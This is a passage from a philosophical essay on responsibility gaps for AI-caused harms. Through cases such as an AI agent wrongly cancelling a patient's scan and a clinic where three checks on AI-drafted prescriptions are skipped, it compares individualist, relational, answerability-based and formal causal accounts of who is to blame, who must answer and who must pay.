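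Apel answers that people first owe it to each other to make sure the tasks get assigned. Someone still has to start that process, and power is probably the best guide to who should. An institution can also assign the tasks in advance. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, compares AI systems with artificial servants in myth and folklore, such as the Golem, a clay protector that people could override. He asks what authority each one had, who could stop it, and how it failed. If a hospital answered these questions in writing about an AI agent before deploying it, it would turn much of its shared responsibility into specific jobs.

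A more troubling worry is that powerful parties, such as a lab that has released a dangerous model, may welcome the idea that users, regulators and the public share responsibility. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* similarly argues that Young's model plays down how culpable American voters were, as a political collective, for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

Young meant her model to supplement liability, so a company that breaks the law or acts recklessly is still liable. Buddeberg adds that the model is meant to stop people from excusing themselves by blaming others. The model also demands the most from the parties with the most power and privilege. Assigning responsibility to a single person can be just as convenient for a company, as Tesla's statement about its customer shows. These are good replies, but they work only if people keep using both models.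 When a company talks about shared responsibility, it is worth checking whether it is accepting new duties or only trying to avoid blame.

### Two verdicts on the cancelled scan

Floridi's network would include the lab, the hospital group, the clerk and whoever designed the booking system. It might also include the agent if the agent learns from its interactions, though in practice the lab or the hospital group would have to correct the agent. All of them start out fully responsible. The clerk and the booking system's designer then resemble the three boats that were already moored, because they were involved in what happened but could not put it right.

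The lab and the hospital group are more like the cyclists. The lab could have made the agent ask before cancelling anything urgent, and the hospital group could have required a person to confirm such cancellations. Either precaution would have been enough, so both parties are fully responsible and neither can excuse itself by blaming the other. On Floridi's view, this holds even if nobody could reasonably have expected them to see the need for these precautions. An individualist would excuse them both in that case. The patient could still insist that they fix the agent and keep checking it until such mistakes are rare.

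Young would need more than one mistaken cancellation to call the case a structural injustice. Suppose, however, that the agent repeatedly cancelled the wrong appointments for patients who struggle to chase them because they work night shifts or speak little of the local language, while other patients were seen sooner thanks to the agent. Responsibility would then extend to the health ministry that sets waiting-time targets and to every hospital group that uses such agents, because these bodies have the most power to change things. The patients with quicker appointments benefit, so they should support reform. Staff unions and patients' associations are already organised to press for it.

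The patient who missed the scan would share this responsibility, since she has a strong interest in change and knows what it is like when the agent fails. That is a lot to ask of someone who is ill, though telling a patients' association what happened might be enough. Sharing this responsibility does not mean she is to blame or should bear the losses from the missed scan. Young leaves the question of who should compensate her to the liability model.

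## Being answerable without being at fault

Floridi makes even careful people fully responsible for putting a harm right. A more modest way to hold them responsible starts from an example in the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck", in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about the accident will be sorry that it happened, but Williams thought the driver would feel something more, because he was the one who did it. He called this feeling *agent-regret*. The driver's friends would rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would find it disturbing if he felt no worse than an onlooker.

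Sussman (2014) explains in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that Williams was arguing against views that allow only remorse, which is for wrongdoers, or the ordinary regret that anyone can feel about a bad event. The driver did nothing wrong, but he is not a bystander either. Still, agent-regret does not by itself show that the driver is responsible for anything, because a feeling can be both natural and mistaken.

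### Strict moral answerability

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the lorry driver to make a claim about responsibility, which he understands as answerability. An eyewitness to the accident only has to report what happened, but someone who is answerable has to give their reasons for acting as they did. Kiener proposes a sufficient condition. A person is morally answerable for a harm if:

- the person caused the harm or contributed to causing it; and
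- the person had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

The driver meets this condition because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, and he meets it even though he fulfilled that obligation. He owes the child's parents an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care, even if they already know the facts, since they may need to hear them from him. A few sentences may be enough. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. "Strict" means that it does not require fault, an idea he takes from Duff.

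Most theorists of answerability would disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and says the lorry driver is not answerable. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) responds to the objection that its title is a contradiction in terms. It would be on Shoemaker's definition, but if answerability just means being open to a legitimate demand for an explanation, someone can owe one after a blameless accident without contradiction.

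Strict answerability has both individualist and relational elements. It depends on facts about the driver, the accident and the link between them, so it is compatible with Kaiserman's Individualism. But it consists in owing an answer to particular people, and Kiener describes it as a moral relationship between those who owe an answer and those entitled to one.

It is also much milder than strict liability in law, where evidence of care does not help a defendant. On Kiener's view, evidence of care is often the main part of the answer and protects the driver from blame.

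### The argument from unmet reasons

Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason "does not evaporate" when someone fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, make it up to them some other way, or at least apologise.

The driver took precautions to keep pedestrians safe, but he hit the child anyway. Kiener suggests that the next best thing he can do now is answer for the accident. Dismissing it as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would disrespect the family and so harm them again. Answering avoids this and also recognises the family's right to demand something from him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what people expect from the driver, not as a proof.

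The step from Gardner is loose. The driver did everything his obligation required, so it is unclear which reason he failed to act on. Kiener replies that what happened still did not match what the precautions aimed at. It might be simpler to say that the driver also had a reason not to run over the child, and that when he hit her, he failed to satisfy that reason, however careful he had been. But everyone has that reason, with or without a special obligation to guard against accidents, so the second part of Kiener's condition would then explain less of why the driver is answerable.

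That part is worth keeping because it limits who has to answer. For example, the miners whose metals went into the hospital's computers don't have to answer to the patient, because they had no obligation to guard against cancelled appointments.

### Responsibility abundance

Kiener's condition does not require control over the outcome or the ability to foresee it, so the gap Matthias describes does not arise for this kind of responsibility. Kiener thinks AI creates the opposite problem, an *abundance* of responsible people. Suppose a self-driving car crashes and kills someone. The engineers had an obligation to build in fail-safes, the testers to try unusual conditions, the interface designers to make the warnings clear, and the user to stay alert. The company's executives had an obligation not to let commercial goals compromise safety. Any of these people who also contributed to the crash,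 even slightly, owes the victim's family an answer.

A person is either answerable or not, but Kiener allows that some people may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first.

He argues that this abundance creates a dilemma. Nobody has the means to hold all these people answerable, but singling out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. The second half seems too pessimistic. If some people have stronger obligations to answer, it isn't arbitrary to start with them. Gong's rule would be another principled way to choose, since it gives priority to people who voluntarily gave up control and expected to benefit. The first half is also easier to deal with if an organisation gathers the answers and presents them together, because the family probably doesn't need to meet every tester.

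Some critics will say that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed but absent. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap, because nobody expects anyone to be. He argues that once people reliably answer for the harms AI causes, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, unless the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. This is convincing for harms that are nobody's fault, since blame would be undeserved.

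### Volunteering to answer

One way out of the dilemma is for somebody to volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener and David Enoch have argued that people can make themselves responsible for something by declaring that they are, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. When Kiener first applied this idea to AI, in 2022, he assumed that responsibility gaps exist and asked whether volunteers could fill them. He argued that people who have been harmed want someone to *owe* them an explanation, not just to give them one. Only those involved in developing or using the system can volunteer, because a stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victims. Volunteers become answerable but not blameworthy, because offering to accept blame doesn't make anyone deserve it.

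Volunteering to answer for a harm is normally a generous choice. It may become a duty when the harm is severe and no one else could give a meaningful answer. An employer can also make answering a condition of taking a job.

Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, defends both strict answerability and the idea that people can take responsibility by volunteering. Some philosophers object that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing, but if strict answerability holds, it doesn't have to. The volunteer was already answerable, and by stepping forward gives the victims permission to single them out, which removes the injustice of doing so. But this also makes refusing less significant than it first seemed, because people who don't volunteer still owe an answer to any victim who asks for one.

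### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, doubts that people always need to take on these obligations before they have them. In one of his examples, Alex's teenage daughter commits an armed robbery. Alex did not encourage her or bring her up badly. Still, something would be wrong if he reacted as any decent stranger would, without apologising or offering to help the victims. Enoch would say that Alex had failed to take on an obligation to do these things, while Goetze thinks he simply failed to do them.

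Enoch objects that this loses a distinction. Suppose the child in Williams's example survives, and the driver ought to visit her in hospital several times. A driver who never visits has refused to take responsibility, while one who visits once and never returns has taken it but not lived up to it. Goetze replies that the first driver neglects all of his obligations and the second only some of them. This reply seems right, and it makes the extra step unnecessary in such cases. Goetze still thinks Enoch's account fits people with weaker connections to a harm.

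These obligations come from *moral entanglement*, the degree to which someone's identity and agency are bound up with what another person or thing does. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals are entangled with the systems they build. They choose the training data and decide when training is complete, so it is hard to say where their agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. Even if they are not to blame when the system causes harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation if possible, and fix the system or perhaps stop building such things. They can also take some credit when the system does good, as parents can for an exemplary child.

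Strong entanglements create duties, while weak ones only give people some reason to help. Someone who left her country long ago and has few ties to it may owe nothing for the wars it fights.

An account based on identity excuses some people it shouldn't. An engineer who works only for the money may care less about her profession than a devoted colleague does, but if they did the same work, she doesn't owe the victims any less. Goetze can reply that what matters is how people *ought* to see themselves. But she ought to see herself as involved because she built the system and had a duty to build it safely, which is close to Kiener's condition.

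Basing answerability on identity can also make too many people answerable. Goetze mentions the demand after the September 11 attacks that all Muslims answer for a few extremists. He calls this overreach, but leaves a full explanation for another occasion. Kiener's condition would not make Muslims in general answerable, because they did nothing to cause the attacks.

### Shared responsibilization in medicine

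In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) describe a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system, perhaps because he has disagreed with it before and been wrong, and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because of the delay.

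Lang and colleagues accept that this leaves a real gap. They propose *shared responsibilization*, in which several parties voluntarily take responsibility for things they are not to blame for, so that nobody has to carry the whole burden. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the system's recommendations to patients and answer for past harm. Developers would try to anticipate the system's errors and stop them from recurring.

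Lang and colleagues think it would be wrong for any of them to refuse, because everyone involved knowingly chose to rely on a system whose workings nobody can see. They borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of *forced supererogation*, in which a person has to choose between doing something especially praiseworthy and doing something wrong but blameless, with no merely acceptable option.

This may fit the radiologist, who has to face a grieving family's anger, but it is too generous to the developer. Correcting a product's errors is an ordinary part of selling it, and a company that could correct them but refuses deserves blame.

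Volunteering to take responsibility also cannot make an opaque system explainable. Lang and colleagues write a short speech for the radiologist, in which he says he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes and is sorry to have failed the patient. He is explaining his own decision to rely on the system, which he could have done without taking on any new responsibility.

### Apologies and payments

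Williams stipulates that the lorry driver was not at fault, so the driver can do little more than acknowledge what he did and say he is sorry. In real cases, an answer can require more than an apology, because people usually ask for one before they know whether anyone was at fault. The radiologist's hospital might have to tell the family how it tested the system and what it did about earlier errors. It could leave all of this out of an apology, but a bad answer could expose negligence.

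An apology can even obscure other people's responsibility. Lang and colleagues suggest that people can take responsibility by saying "it was my fault" even if they don't believe it. A family that hears this from the radiologist may stop asking whether the hospital should have bought the system. It would be more honest for him to say that the decision was his, explain why he made it, and promise to help them find out what else happened.

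A more serious worry is that victims will receive explanations but no compensation, since strict answerability entitles them only to explanations. But the argument for strict answerability supports more than that. If the family can still go to the beach tomorrow, Gardner's parent should take them as well as explain why there was no trip today. Similarly, if a patient has missed a scan, the next best thing is to provide one promptly, along with treatment and help with the costs of the delay. Goetze counts compensation among the duties of computing professionals, and Lang and colleagues say that hospitals should perhaps help compensate patients for their losses.

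Payments are harder to share than answers, though. Six people can each give a patient a full answer, but if each paid her full losses, she would get six times what she lost. Even if all six are answerable, it remains unclear how much each should pay, and each may wait for the others to pay first.

### Who answers for the cancelled scan

Suppose the lab and the hospital group both took every reasonable precaution, so the individualist finds nobody to blame. Under Kiener's condition, both still owe the patient an answer, because each contributed to the cancellation and had an obligation to guard against wrong cancellations. The clerk owes her an answer too, because Kiener assumes that everyone who uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against its normal risks. But the clerk might only need to say that there was a backlog and that nobody had warned the staff about false duplicates.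 Whoever chose the booking system's codes owes an answer only if preventing mix-ups between appointments was part of that job.

The patient should not have to find all these people, so the hospital group should gather their answers for her. Explaining a cancellation and arranging a prompt scan are not heroic acts, so the group would be to blame if it refused, even though it was not to blame for the cancellation. The lab should find out why its model mistakes follow-up scans for duplicates or, if it can't, stop the model from cancelling them. The clerk may decline to defend a policy that other people made.

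The hospital group should also cover the costs of the delay straight away and ask the lab for a share later. It owes her this because it had a reason to get her scanned on time, and that reason still applied after the agent cancelled the appointment.

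## Whether sharing responsibility closes the gap or widens it

Kiener would have the lab, the hospital group and the clerk all answer to the patient, and Floridi starts by holding everyone in the network fully responsible. Adding responsible parties seems to close the responsibility gap, but it could also widen it, because people who share responsibility with many others may take less care and find it easier to blame someone else.

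### Three skipped checks

Suppose a clinic uses an AI model to draft prescriptions. The developer has to test the model for dosage errors, the clinic (the deployer) has to screen the model's drafts against patients' records, and the doctor (the user) has to read each draft before signing it. Any two of these checks together would catch a dangerous dose, but one alone would miss it. A patient is therefore harmed if at least two parties skip their checks, and in this case all three do.

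Under the but-for test, the simplest legal test for causation, a party caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without that party's conduct. If the developer had run its tests, the clinic and the doctor would still have skipped their checks, and the patient would still have come to harm. The same reasoning applies to the clinic and the doctor, so under this test nobody caused the harm.

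Porter and colleagues use the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), a legal test that gives the opposite answer. The developer's and the clinic's omissions were together enough for the harm, and neither was enough alone, so both are causes. The doctor's omission is also a cause, because it was enough when combined with either of the others.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test does not define "sufficient", and prefers an explicit model of what depends on what. Whether one party counts as a cause can then depend on which options the model gives another party. Suppose 14 units of waste in a river are enough to injure someone, and one factory discharges 15 units while another discharges 13. If the first factory can only discharge everything or nothing, the second factory's waste never makes a difference, so it is not a cause. If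 the first could have discharged 4 units, the second factory's 13 would have made the difference, so it is a cause.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, also make responsibility a matter of degree. A party that caused the outcome gets 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party, and a party that did not cause it gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes have to switch before any remaining vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the clinic example, one other party has to do its check before the harm depends on the developer, so the developer gets 1/2. The clinic and the doctor also get 1/2 each, for a total of 1.5, whereas an equal division would give each party 1/3.

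Halpern calls this measure naive and suggests alternatives such as 1/2^*k*, which would reduce each voter's degree to 1/32 but leave the three parties in the clinic at 1/2. Both versions have the odd consequence that the doctor halves the developer's and the clinic's responsibility by not reading the draft. If the doctor had read it, the harm would have depended on the developer and on the clinic, so each would have had a degree of 1.

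### Why responsibility is not a pie

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman warned in 1985 against thinking of responsibility as a pie, with smaller slices for everyone when more people are responsible. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, his death is *overdetermined*. It would be strange if one assassin were less responsible for the killing just because the other also fired.

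In a variation, the man would survive one bullet but not two, so the shots are *joint* causes of his death. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is still as responsible as a lone killer would be. Other individualists think each is less responsible, because each did only part of the killing. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each assassin a higher score when both bullets were necessary (1) than when either would have been enough (1/2).

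The rankings differ because Chockler and Halpern measure how close each party came to deciding the outcome, while the rival view measures what share of the outcome each party caused. Neither is a good measure of blame, because the developer's carelessness was just as bad whether or not the doctor was careless too. An individualist can blame each party for the risk it took without dividing the blame between them.

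Compensation is a fixed total to be divided, since the payments should add up to what the patient lost. Much of the worry that sharing responsibility dilutes it comes from treating blame the same way.

### When every skip was reasonable

Chockler and Halpern separately define *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what a party *should* have known, so a doctor can't escape blame by never reading about a drug's side effects.

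Suppose the developer thought the clinic and the doctor each had a 1% chance of skipping their check, independently of each other. That gives a 1.98% chance that exactly one would skip, making the developer's degree of responsibility 1, and a 0.01% chance that both would, making it 1/2. The developer's degree of blame is therefore about 0.02. If it had put each one's chance of skipping at 50%, its degree of blame would have been 0.625.

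Now suppose that each skipped check was reasonable. The developer was fixing a security flaw that put thousands of patients at risk, the clinic's records were offline, and the doctor was treating a heart attack. Each had very good reason to expect the other two to do their checks. All three are still causes on the NESS test, each with a degree of causal responsibility of 1/2 on one measure and 1/3 on another. But blameworthiness requires fault, and none of them was at fault, so nobody is blameworthy on either measure or any other division of causal responsibility.

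Chockler and Halpern's formula still gives each party a degree of blame of 0.02 because it leaves out people's intentions and what else they could have done. Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgments need both.

Sharing responsibility therefore cannot close a gap in blame if nobody did anything wrong. But such a case may not contain a gap. As Da Silva notes, nobody expects to find a culprit for a storm if people took all reasonable precautions. Three unrelated emergencies on the same day are a little like a storm. But if emergencies were common at the clinic, somebody should have made sure that at least two checks would happen anyway, and that person may be to blame.

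### Voids, fragments and dictators

Several formal results suggest that gaps are hard to avoid when people decide together. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) count someone as responsible for a feature of an outcome if that person helped to cause that feature, by the NESS test, and could have done something less likely to contribute to it. In earlier work, they used a similar idea, which they call *avoidance potential*, to assign responsibility to individuals in cases of many hands.

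A *void* is a feature of the outcome for which nobody is responsible. Responsibility is *fragmented* when different people are responsible for different features. For example, a hiring committee has to choose between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, and Ben and Charlie are both men. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favour of Ben. Alice's supporter is responsible for the job going to a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but not for the job going to a man.

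Braham and van Hees prove that, for decisions with at least three possible outcomes, any procedure that can never produce voids or fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome. The theorem is often associated with the *discursive dilemma*, in which a three-member committee votes separately on three conditions for a plan. Each member rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the plan, but every condition passes by two votes to one and the plan goes ahead. Philip Pettit thinks that perhaps no member is responsible for this. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have stopped the plan by voting against more of the conditions, even ones they thought it met.

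The theorem need not trouble an individualist, since people who did different things should be responsible for different things. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, but they worry that fragmentation makes people's responsibility harder to compare, which helps anyone who wants to dodge blame.

A relational theorist would reject the assumption that only people's conduct matters. Braham and van Hees set aside roles and community relations, but a hospital's chief executive may have to answer for every feature of a committee's decision, including those she voted against, because answering for the hospital is her job. She would not need a dictator's powers to have that responsibility. An individualist could accept this as a form of accountability and still deny that she is to blame for everything.

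The definition of responsibility covers the clinic, but the theorem does not, because the only outcomes there are harm and no harm. If a party thought the others might skip their checks, it is responsible, because it could have made itself less likely to contribute to the harm by doing its own check. If all three were justifiably certain that the others would do their checks, none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void. They think such voids are rare in committees but are less confident about decisions that people make separately, as developers, deployers and users usually do.

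### Responsibility for the gap

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a much stricter test. A party is responsible only if it could have *guaranteed* that the harm would not happen, whatever anyone else did. There is a gap if no party could have done this, and *diffusion* if more than one could. When the three parties in the clinic act independently, none can guarantee that the harm will not happen, because the other two might both skip.

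Acting in order can help, since later parties know what earlier ones did. If the developer runs its tests and the clinic then skips its screening, the doctor can guarantee the patient's safety by reading the draft. But if the developer and the clinic both skip their checks, the harm is already certain and the doctor can't prevent it, so the gap remains.

Jiang and Naumov's example of this problem is a death row prisoner's request for clemency. In many US states, the prisoner lives only if a board and then the governor support the request. The board cannot guarantee the prisoner's life, because the governor may refuse, and the governor cannot save the prisoner if the board refuses. So when the board rejects an innocent prisoner's request, nobody is responsible for the execution.

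Most people would say that the board is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a way to agree with them by asking who is responsible for the gap. A party is *second-order responsible* if it could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any harm that followed. The board could have done this by supporting the request, which would have left the prisoner's life entirely up to the governor. In the clinic case, the developer is second-order responsible because it could have acted so that the harm would happen only if someone able to prevent it chose not to. The clinic is too, because doing its screening would have left the doctor able to prevent the harm. The doctor, who acted last, is not second-order responsible.

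If nobody is second-order responsible, one can ask who is responsible for that. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some level up to *n*. This idea is useful for organisations. If nobody at a hospital had the job of checking an AI agent's cancellations, whoever should have assigned that job is responsible for the gap.

The proof assumes that everyone knows what earlier parties did, but doctors rarely know which tests a developer ran. Requiring a guarantee is also too strict, even for an individualist. A speeding driver who hits a pedestrian is responsible for the collision, even though slowing down would not have guaranteed the pedestrian's safety, since another car could still have hit them.

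A relational theorist would object that the test covers only what each party could do alone. The developer and the clinic could have agreed to do their checks, and they may have owed patients such an agreement. Jiang and Naumov discuss this sort of group responsibility but worry that it creates a "circle of blame", in which each member points to another.

They also show that finding gaps in advance can be very hard. To rule one out, a designer has to show that, for every possible course of events, someone had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. The number of combinations grows so fast that probably no quick method works for every large organisation.

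### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some combinations of people and AI agents make it impossible to assign responsibility properly. They set four conditions:

- *Attributability*: only parties whose own actions affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
- *Foreseeability*: a party's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given the outcome, knowing what it was about to do.
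- *Non-vacuity*: at least one party has more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

Their theorem is about feedback loops in which people and AI agents keep reacting to each other. They score an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, each measured from 0 to 1. They argue that if Λ is the lowest score in the loop, there are outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of *n* parties, the shares of responsibility can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/*n*.

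For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.72, each party can bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility, or 0.84 together, and the remaining 0.16 belongs to nobody. More audits would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous. The limit exists only in loops, so the theorem does not apply to three parties who each skip a check once. Tibebu and Shemtaga's tests on 3,000 computer-generated systems confirm that their formulas are consistent with each other, but not that real AI agents work this way.

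The completeness condition assumes that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided among people, so an individualist who agrees with Zimmerman can reject it. If three people each bear responsibility of 0.28, that may be exactly as much as each deserves, and the sum of 0.84 need not mean that any responsibility is missing.

The argument about foresight also seems mistaken. It implies that when Λ is 1, nobody could have given the outcome a probability above zero. But people can be unable to predict an outcome without thinking it impossible. For example, someone with no idea how a coin will land gives heads a probability of 1/2.

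Tibebu and Shemtaga say the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if one adopts a relational version of attributability, which requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome. They associate this version with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. However, they also assume that a party who cannot affect an outcome cannot foresee it. Under the foreseeability condition, everyone outside the loop therefore still has a share of zero, and those inside it still cannot make up the total. A relational theorist would have to reject this condition too. Kiener does so in an account of answerability, but the condition is harder to reject in an account of blame.

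### When sharing makes people careless

The three checks in the clinic also show how sharing a task can make harm more or less likely. If a single party is in charge of one decisive check and skips it 10% of the time, patients are unprotected 10% of the time. If three parties share the work as in the clinic, and each independently skips 10% of the time, at least two of them skip, leaving patients unprotected, only 2.8% of the time. But if each relaxes because the others are there and skips 20% of the time, the figure rises to 10.4%, slightly worse than with a single party. At 30%, it is 21.6%.

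Having several parties each run a check protects patients from one party's mistake, but it also gives every party an excuse, since each can truthfully say that its own check would have made no difference. Rejecting the idea that blame is a fixed amount to be divided among the parties removes this excuse, because each party is then fully to blame for carelessly skipping its own check, though it may still be tempted to skip it.

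### Whether AI creates a new gap

Nothing in the clinic case depends on AI. A badly printed drug label could have got past three checks in the same way. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap for AI always reduces to an older problem. Depending on what kind of agency AI systems have, that problem is either the problem of many hands or the question of whether collective agents can be responsible.

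Sharing responsibility plausibly closes the gap for most AI harms, which involve several organisations. This is less plausible when one person builds and uses a learning machine alone. If the machine is an agent, perhaps it and the person form a collective. Otherwise, the person has no one to share responsibility with and Matthias's problem remains, although such cases may be rare.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* is a failure to give the right parties control. The clinic could have both problems. If it kept no records of who did which check, investigators might never find out who was careless. The doctor who signs the prescription also has too little power to stop a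 dangerous one alone. The clinic could fix the first problem by keeping better records and the second by holding back every prescription until two checks are complete.

Veluwenkamp's proposal has the advantage of directing attention to things people can fix before anyone is harmed. But a patient may still be harmed when the records are complete and the right people have control, and then neither new concept applies. That is the right result if nobody is to blame, but the patient could still be entitled to an answer.

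### Gaps worth keeping

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks people should welcome some responsibility gaps. In a *tragic choice*, someone cannot meet all their obligations, and whatever they do leaves a moral stain. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator faces such a choice. She might persuade herself that there is a right answer, leave the decision to someone else, or make it herself and accept responsibility for it.

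Leaving a distressing choice to another person moves the distress to that person. Social media companies, for example, pay moderators to judge disturbing posts so that other people don't have to see them. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but this spares people the burden only if nobody traces responsibility for the choice back to them, which leaves a responsibility gap.

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems. Cancelling an urgent scan by mistake was not a tragic choice, though deciding which of two urgent patients gets the last appointment of the day might be.

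The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice does not reduce anyone's responsibility for it. On his view, if a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it could not be, and that people should not bear so much responsibility for tragic choices. He also discusses *agency laundering*, in which a company uses a machine to obscure its part in a harm. Critics have accused Facebook of this over antisemitic advertisements that its algorithms helped spread.

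Danaher is right that blaming a doctor for a choice with no good options is often cruel. But a machine that allocates ventilators needs a rule for comparing patients, and choosing that rule can be as tragic as choosing between two people at a bedside. The family of a patient who did not get a ventilator can also reasonably ask why, and someone should have to explain the decision to them, even if it may be better to blame no one.

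### Which gap each view closes

Da Silva warns that filling one kind of responsibility gap can leave another open, since someone can explain a harm even if nobody is to blame for it or pays for the loss. The views that assign responsibility for the cancelled scan most widely mainly add people who should answer for it or prevent another cancellation, and add far fewer who deserve blame.

| View | Verdict on the cancelled scan | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves or opens |
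|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist: control and knowledge | The hospital group is to blame if it neglected an affordable precaution, and the lab if it hid a known fault. If everyone was careful, nobody is to blame. | Blame, when someone was careless | Nobody has to answer if everyone was careful |
| Relational self: roles and relationships | The hospital group owes the patient an explanation and a prompt new scan, even without fault. | Who must look after the patient | How to divide blame between the parties |
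| Responsibility as a practice | Someone with authority at the hospital group must face the patient. Resentment is fitting only if the managers were indifferent. | The vulnerability gap | Blame, when the managers cared and took precautions |
| Floridi's network | The lab and the hospital group are each fully responsible for fixing the agent. | Who must correct the system | Unfair burdens on careful parties, and too much caution |
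| Young's social connection model | If the agent repeatedly fails disadvantaged patients, the ministry, hospital groups, unions and patients share responsibility for reform. | Who must change unjust arrangements | Who compensates this patient, and how much each party must do |
| Kiener's strict answerability | The lab, the hospital group and the clerk all owe the patient an answer, even if they were careful. | Answers, when nobody was at fault | Responsibility abundance, and how to divide the costs |

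## Whether a company or an AI model can itself be responsible

The verdicts on the cancelled scan rest on the assumptions that the lab and the hospital group can be to blame and that the appointment agent is only a cause. Both need a defence, because a company has no mind apart from the people in it, while an AI model can discuss moral reasons at length. If the hospital group can be responsible, it is not obvious why the agent can't be.

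### When a group is fit to be held responsible

The philosopher Christian List argues that some groups can be responsible in their own right. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions, adapted from a book he wrote with Philip Pettit. An entity is fit to be held responsible if it has:

- *moral agency*: it pursues goals, and it can judge its options right or wrong and let those judgments guide it;
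- *relevant information*: it has, or could reasonably get, what it needs to make those judgments; and
- *free choice*: it has the control needed to choose between its options.

The first condition rules out a crowd of pedestrians, who may injure people in a stampede but have no way to decide anything together. A company can meet it by having procedures, such as review by an ethics committee, whose conclusions change what the company does. The second and third are versions of the epistemic and control conditions.

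List uses an example to answer the possible objection that a company's judgments are just its members' judgments. The example goes back to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager and has the same structure as the discursive dilemma. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

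| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do the act? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on the first three questions and derives its verdict from the answers, it finds the defendant liable, although every judge thinks he isn't. More generally, a democratic group cannot always adopt the majority's view on each of several connected questions and remain consistent. List concludes that a group's actions belong to the group, much as a person's actions belong to the person and not to her cerebellum.

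The example shows that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds, but not that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. If the contract was invalid, the verdict is wrong, and the mistake was made by Judges 2 and 3, who both voted that it was valid. Whenever this procedure wrongly makes someone liable, most of the judges must have got at least one question wrong. They may have a good excuse, such as misleading evidence, but then the court seems to have the same excuse.

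The *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster is a better example. The official inquiry found terrible safety standards throughout the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible in proportion to the deaths, because the law required them to find a liable individual. List thinks the company itself should have been held responsible. He accepts that wanting a culprit does not prove there is one, and that the company could be responsible only if it was capable of judging its own conduct.

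A company with no safety procedures might therefore fail the first condition, and so escape blame because it was badly organised. To prevent this, List proposes licensing powerful organisations only if they can show that they meet the conditions. If the ferry company did not meet them, it should not have been allowed to run a ferry. Licensing protects future passengers, but blame for the deaths that have already happened would have to go to the people who set the company up that way or let it operate.

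List calls his opponents "individualists", meaning people who think only humans can be responsible. Kaiserman's principle, by contrast, allows a company to be one of the parties, as long as the company's responsibility depends on what the company itself did, knew and controlled.

### From companies to AI systems

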